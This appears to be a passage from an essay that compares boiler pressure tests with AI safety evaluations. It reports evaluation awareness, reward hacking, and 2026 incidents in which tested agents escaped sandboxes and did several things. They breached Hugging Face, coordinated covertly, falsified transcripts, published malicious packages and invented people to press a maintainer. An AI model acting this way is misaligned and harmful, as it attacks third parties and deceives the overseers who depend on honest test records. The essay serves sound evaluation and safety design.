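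Recent system cards give more detail on whether models recognise that they are being tested than on how this changes their behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it used a separate model to review transcripts and internal signals, and judged that awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. On *LessWrong*, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the test results are too favourable.

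Testers have already set results aside because models recognised that they were being tested. According to a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and other extreme acts because the model had often recognised them as tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model for the same reason.

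A test can therefore become less reliable even if the model does not deteriorate. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that each generation of models is better at noticing artificial details, so a newer model may recognise as artificial a test that seemed realistic to an older one. If a developer runs the same test every year, scores might improve because the models have become safer or because they have become better at recognising the test.

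### Training on the test

When a red team finds a way past a model's safeguards, the developer usually trains the model to resist it. The next test score may then rise without the model getting any better at resisting other attacks. Patching one leaking seam in a boiler also leaves the other seams no stronger, but repeating the water-pressure test checks all of them, whereas repeating a red team's old attacks checks only the weaknesses that the developer has already patched.

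Testers can check whether retraining has fixed more than the known attacks by keeping some attacks secret. Suppose a red team finds 40 attacks that work, gives the developer 30 and holds back 10. After retraining, all 30 fail. If 8 of the 10 secret attacks still work, the developer has mainly patched individual weaknesses. If all 10 fail, the improvement probably extends beyond the 30 known attacks, although the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the success rate of similar attacks is still 26 per cent. Because the secret attacks came from the same team, the result is also weak evidence about methods that the team did not consider. If the developer trains on the secret attacks too, the testers need a new set.

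Checks on unfamiliar cases have given mixed results. On Peralice's set of programming traps, Fable 5.2's cheating rate was near zero on almost every task and about 10 per cent overall. Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated about three times as often. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate task that had a flawed scoring system and was not designed as a trap. Peralice concluded that it exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Fable 5.2 might have done better on the traps because it was trained on similar ones or because it could recognise them, and the experiment can't show which.

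OpenAI's tests of o3 also show that a model can improve on one test while getting worse on another. Between the end of the training stage OpenAI studied and the model's release, misaligned actions in the log-falsification test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In the test that gave the model a reason to answer badly, they rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. A developer who repeated only the first test would have missed this rise. Even the improvement is uncertain, because o3 also stopped writing about oversight and grading in most of the log tests, and OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had only stopped putting such thoughts into words.

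Training on known failures can still improve a model's behaviour more generally. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, and says that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the company's own account, but real use is a demanding check because it includes situations that no test covered.

OpenAI also runs AI agents that search for new failures instead of repeating a fixed list of tests. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that what these agents find depends on their access and resources, and does not show how common a failure is in service. The agents can show that a patched model still has other weaknesses, but if they find none, the model may still have some.

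### A rule for retesting

A company that has tested an office agent can schedule retests for only some of the changes that could make the result unreliable. For the others, it has to watch for an event and retest when it happens.

| Event | Result that no longer holds | Can the company know the date in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including harmless fine-tuning | All results from the old weights | Yes, if it controls the change |
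| New instructions, tools or platform | Results that depend on how the agent works | Yes, if it controls the change |
| Memory grows beyond the tested size | Rate of violations caused by memory | Yes, from the rate of growth |
| Users bring a different kind of work | Estimated failure rate in service | Rarely |
| Someone finds a more effective attack | Estimated effort needed to break the safeguards | No |
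| Evidence that the model behaves differently when it recognises the test | The affected results, from the day of the test | No |
| The developer trains on the test's attacks | The score on those attacks | Yes, if the developer discloses it |

The company could apply the half-life rule from API 510 to memory. Suppose it will accept memory-related violations on at most 10 per cent of a fixed set of 40 requests. It finds none when the memory is empty and two, or 5 per cent, after 2,000 interactions. If violations keep rising at the same rate, the agent will reach the limit after another 2,000 interactions. The company should therefore retest after half of that, or 1,000 interactions, which will take 20 days at 50 interactions a day.

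Two violations in 40 requests are too few to give a reliable date, since the true rate could be from about 0.6 to 17 per cent, and the agent might already be over the limit. With 50 violations in 1,000 requests, the estimate would still be 5 per cent, but the range would narrow to about 4 to 7. The company would also have to measure again if it changed the memory's design, because the old growth rate might no longer apply.

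No similar calculation gives the date of the next successful attack. The company could retest every three months, but it would be choosing the interval by judgement, as Congress did with its yearly boiler tests. If someone published a working attack the day after a test, the company would need to retest at once.

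## Keeping a failed test from doing harm

A proof test is meant to break weak items, and every retest is another chance for one to break. Engineers can use such a test only if they can tolerate a failure during it. Boiler inspectors limit the damage by filling the boiler with cold water, which pushes on the wall as hard as air or steam at the same pressure but releases far less energy if the wall gives way.

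### Energy stored in water, air and steam

Water under pressure stores energy because the pump has squeezed it slightly, and it springs back when the pressure comes off. The energy is

energy in water = P²V ÷ 2K

P is the gauge pressure, V is the volume, and K is the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a substance resists squeezing. For water K is about 2.2 billion pascals, and 10 bar is 1 million pascals. A cubic metre of water at that pressure therefore stores about 230 joules, enough to lift a 23 kg sack by one metre. The water has shrunk by less than half a litre, so the pressure disappears once that much leaks out.

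Air keeps pushing as it expands, until its pressure has fallen to that of the atmosphere. If this happens too fast for heat to flow in, the energy is

energy from air = (P₁V ÷ (γ − 1)) × [1 − (P₂ ÷ P₁)^((γ − 1) ÷ γ)]

This formula uses absolute pressures, which include the atmosphere's 1 bar, so P₁ is 11 bar and P₂ is 1 bar. The constant γ, which is 1.4 for air, reflects how much the gas cools as it expands. The energy is about 1.4 million joules, or 6,000 times as much as for water.

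The water in a working boiler is more dangerous than either. At 10 bar it boils at 184°C instead of 100°C. If the shell opens, the pressure falls and the water is suddenly far above its boiling point. About a seventh of it flashes to steam, and that steam takes up more than 200 times the space the water did.

| One cubic metre at 10 bar gauge | Energy released on bursting |
|---|---|
| Cold water | about 230 joules |
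| Air | about 1.4 million joules |
| Water at its boiling point (from steam tables) | up to about 50 million joules |

The crew fills the boiler to the top because even a small pocket of trapped air would store more energy than the water. If 10 litres of air stayed behind in a boiler holding a cubic metre, the pump would squeeze it to less than a litre, and it would hold about 1,200 joules, five times as much as all the water. The stretched metal also stores energy. In the 42-inch boiler from the earlier examples, this is about 400 joules for each cubic metre of water, which is still tiny compared with the energy of the same volume of air or steam.

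So little energy was involved that engineers could even burst a boiler deliberately. Pole's *Life of Sir William Fairbairn* describes how Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer and boilermaker, pumped up a locomotive boiler until it failed. Fairbairn reported the results in 1853 and inferred that such a boiler would bear 300 to 350 psi. He also measured how fast the pressure would rise with the fire burning and the safety valve shut, and found that it would reach bursting point in about half an hour.

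### Tests that killed or threw metal

In July 1858 a locomotive exploded during testing at the Atlas Works in Manchester and killed nine people. Pole lists it among the accidents that Fairbairn investigated, but does not mention the pressure or whether the engine was in steam. It probably was, because a boiler holding 3 cubic metres of cold water at 10 bar would store only about 2,000 joules, including the energy in the metal, which is too little to plausibly kill nine people. Makers also had reason to run new locomotives in steam, because a cold test can't show whether the engine works.

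Cold water is not always safe either, because the energy it stores rises with the square of the pressure. In December 1965 the Wolverhampton firm John Thompson was testing an ammonia plant vessel with steel walls 150 mm thick. According to TWI's *John Thompson pressure vessel*, the design pressure was 350 bar and the test was supposed to reach 480. The bolted joint at one end leaked, so the crew pressurised the vessel several times. When the pressure first reached 340 bar, the vessel broke with "a kind of dull thud". Four large pieces flew off, and one weighing about two tonnes went through the workshop wall and landed about 46 metres away. Only one person was hurt, and the injury was minor.

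At 340 bar a cubic metre of water stores about 260,000 joules, more than 1,000 times as much as at 10 bar. The vessel held roughly 40 cubic metres, so the water alone stored about 10 million joules. Throwing two tonnes 46 metres takes at least 450,000 joules, less than 5 per cent of that. Water was still a better choice than air, which would have released over 250 times as much energy at the same pressure.

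The fracture began at two small cracks beside a weld, probably caused by hydrogen. The cracks spread into weld metal that was brittle because the furnace had not heated it enough after welding. The vessel was designed for 120°C, but the water and the workshop were below 10°C, which made the steel even more brittle. The investigators recommended testing at temperatures above the range in which the steel turns brittle. Passing a cold test rules out smaller cracks, as in the F-111 tests, but the cold also makes a violent break more likely. Warming the water makes the test safer and closer to service conditions.

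### AI agents that acted outside the test

A model that only writes text can usually fail a test safely, because its harmful answer stays on the tester's computer. An agent acts through its tools, so testers run it in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. In tests of hacking ability, they also tend to switch off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, to learn the most the model can do.

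In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents had acted on real systems during such tests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the controls | Left open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Scale | About 700 agents joined one attack | 6 of 141,006 runs reviewed | 10 of 122 runs |
| Result | Breach of Hugging Face's systems | Breach of three organisations | 19 unsanctioned actions, with no real-world harm found |
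| First action | 8 July | April | 25 July |
| Discovery | 19 July | 23–24 July | 28 July |

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they shared an internal service that supplied software and could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents exploited flaws in the service to get online. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, which required only the access they had been given for installing software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

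Impossible tasks contributed to the breach. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat had become more common during training and had sometimes earned rewards.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. About 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated contained small passages that agents had falsified. An escaped agent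 can therefore damage the test record as well as other people's systems. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, although they say those agents are often unreliable.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the tests. One of its teams saw forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents in the same test but decided the run could continue. After the agents crashed the shared service on 4 July, the company blocked the route it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

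Anthropic's agents could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that ran the tests with it. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the incidents.

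AISI opened the connection itself so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused. AISI noticed only when a general security alert picked up unusual traffic, and then stopped every run within an hour. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert.

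A burst boiler stops being dangerous once the pressure has gone, but an escaped agent can keep acting until someone notices. All three organisations therefore promised better monitoring as well as tighter control of networks. AISI and OpenAI want to block or stop dangerous activity while a test is running. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This check favours the monitors, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the same incident. OpenAI also wants several independent barriers, because a shared weakness could defeat them all at once, as it can in N-version programming.

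Anthropic plans stricter checks on outside companies and says clearer instructions about permitted targets might have prevented its incidents. AISI is adding checks that every task can be solved in the intended way.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, after the first disclosures, AISI and a second testing organisation announced more cases on the same day in August. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. METR can publish findings about incidents without Anthropic's prior approval, apart from limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. On 5 November, METR published a report on AI's role in speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian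 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents.

### Isolation against realism

Using water instead of steam makes a boiler test safer without making it less demanding, because the force on the wall depends only on the pressure. AI testers have no such substitute. Replacing the internet with a simulation changes what the agent reads, which can change what it does.

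Testers can repeat a simulation thousands of times, change one detail at a time and let an attack run to its end. But an attack on a simulated company doesn't show that the agent would attack a real one, since attacking may be what the agent is supposed to do in the exercise. Good behaviour is also ambiguous if the agent recognises the test.

Anthropic's three incidents show that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it believes its target is real. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was not. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs, but carried on. In a sealed simulation, all three models might have attacked, and this difference would not have appeared. Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled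 comparison, so they can't establish that newer models are more careful.

Simulations also leave out whatever their designers did not think to include. An agent can't invent false identities to pressure a software maintainer if the simulated network contains no maintainer. AISI says it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way.

Live access reveals such behaviour but gives a poor estimate of how common it is. In AISI's test, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent) included unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI can't repeat the test unchanged to get a better figure, because that would put at risk people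 who never agreed to take part. Even with a live connection, AISI's evidence on whether the agents knew their actions were real is mixed.

Switching off safeguards makes a boiler test or an AI test less like normal use. In preliminary experiments, when OpenAI gave its agents the instructions and software that its customers use, their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. So although the July breach is strong evidence of what the models could do, it is a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do it.

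Testers can also give an agent access to only part of the internet. An agent that needs tools could download stored copies of them, with no way to post messages or open accounts. This would have prevented most of what AISI saw, but the service that supplies the copies can also fail, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a service of this kind.

Testers could also divide the work between two tests. They would switch off the safeguards only in a sealed simulation, to measure the most an agent can do, and keep every safeguard on whenever the agent has live access. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their released products would have caught or blocked the behaviour in their incidents. Neither test would show what an agent without safeguards does among real people, which is also the situation where a failed test does the most harm.
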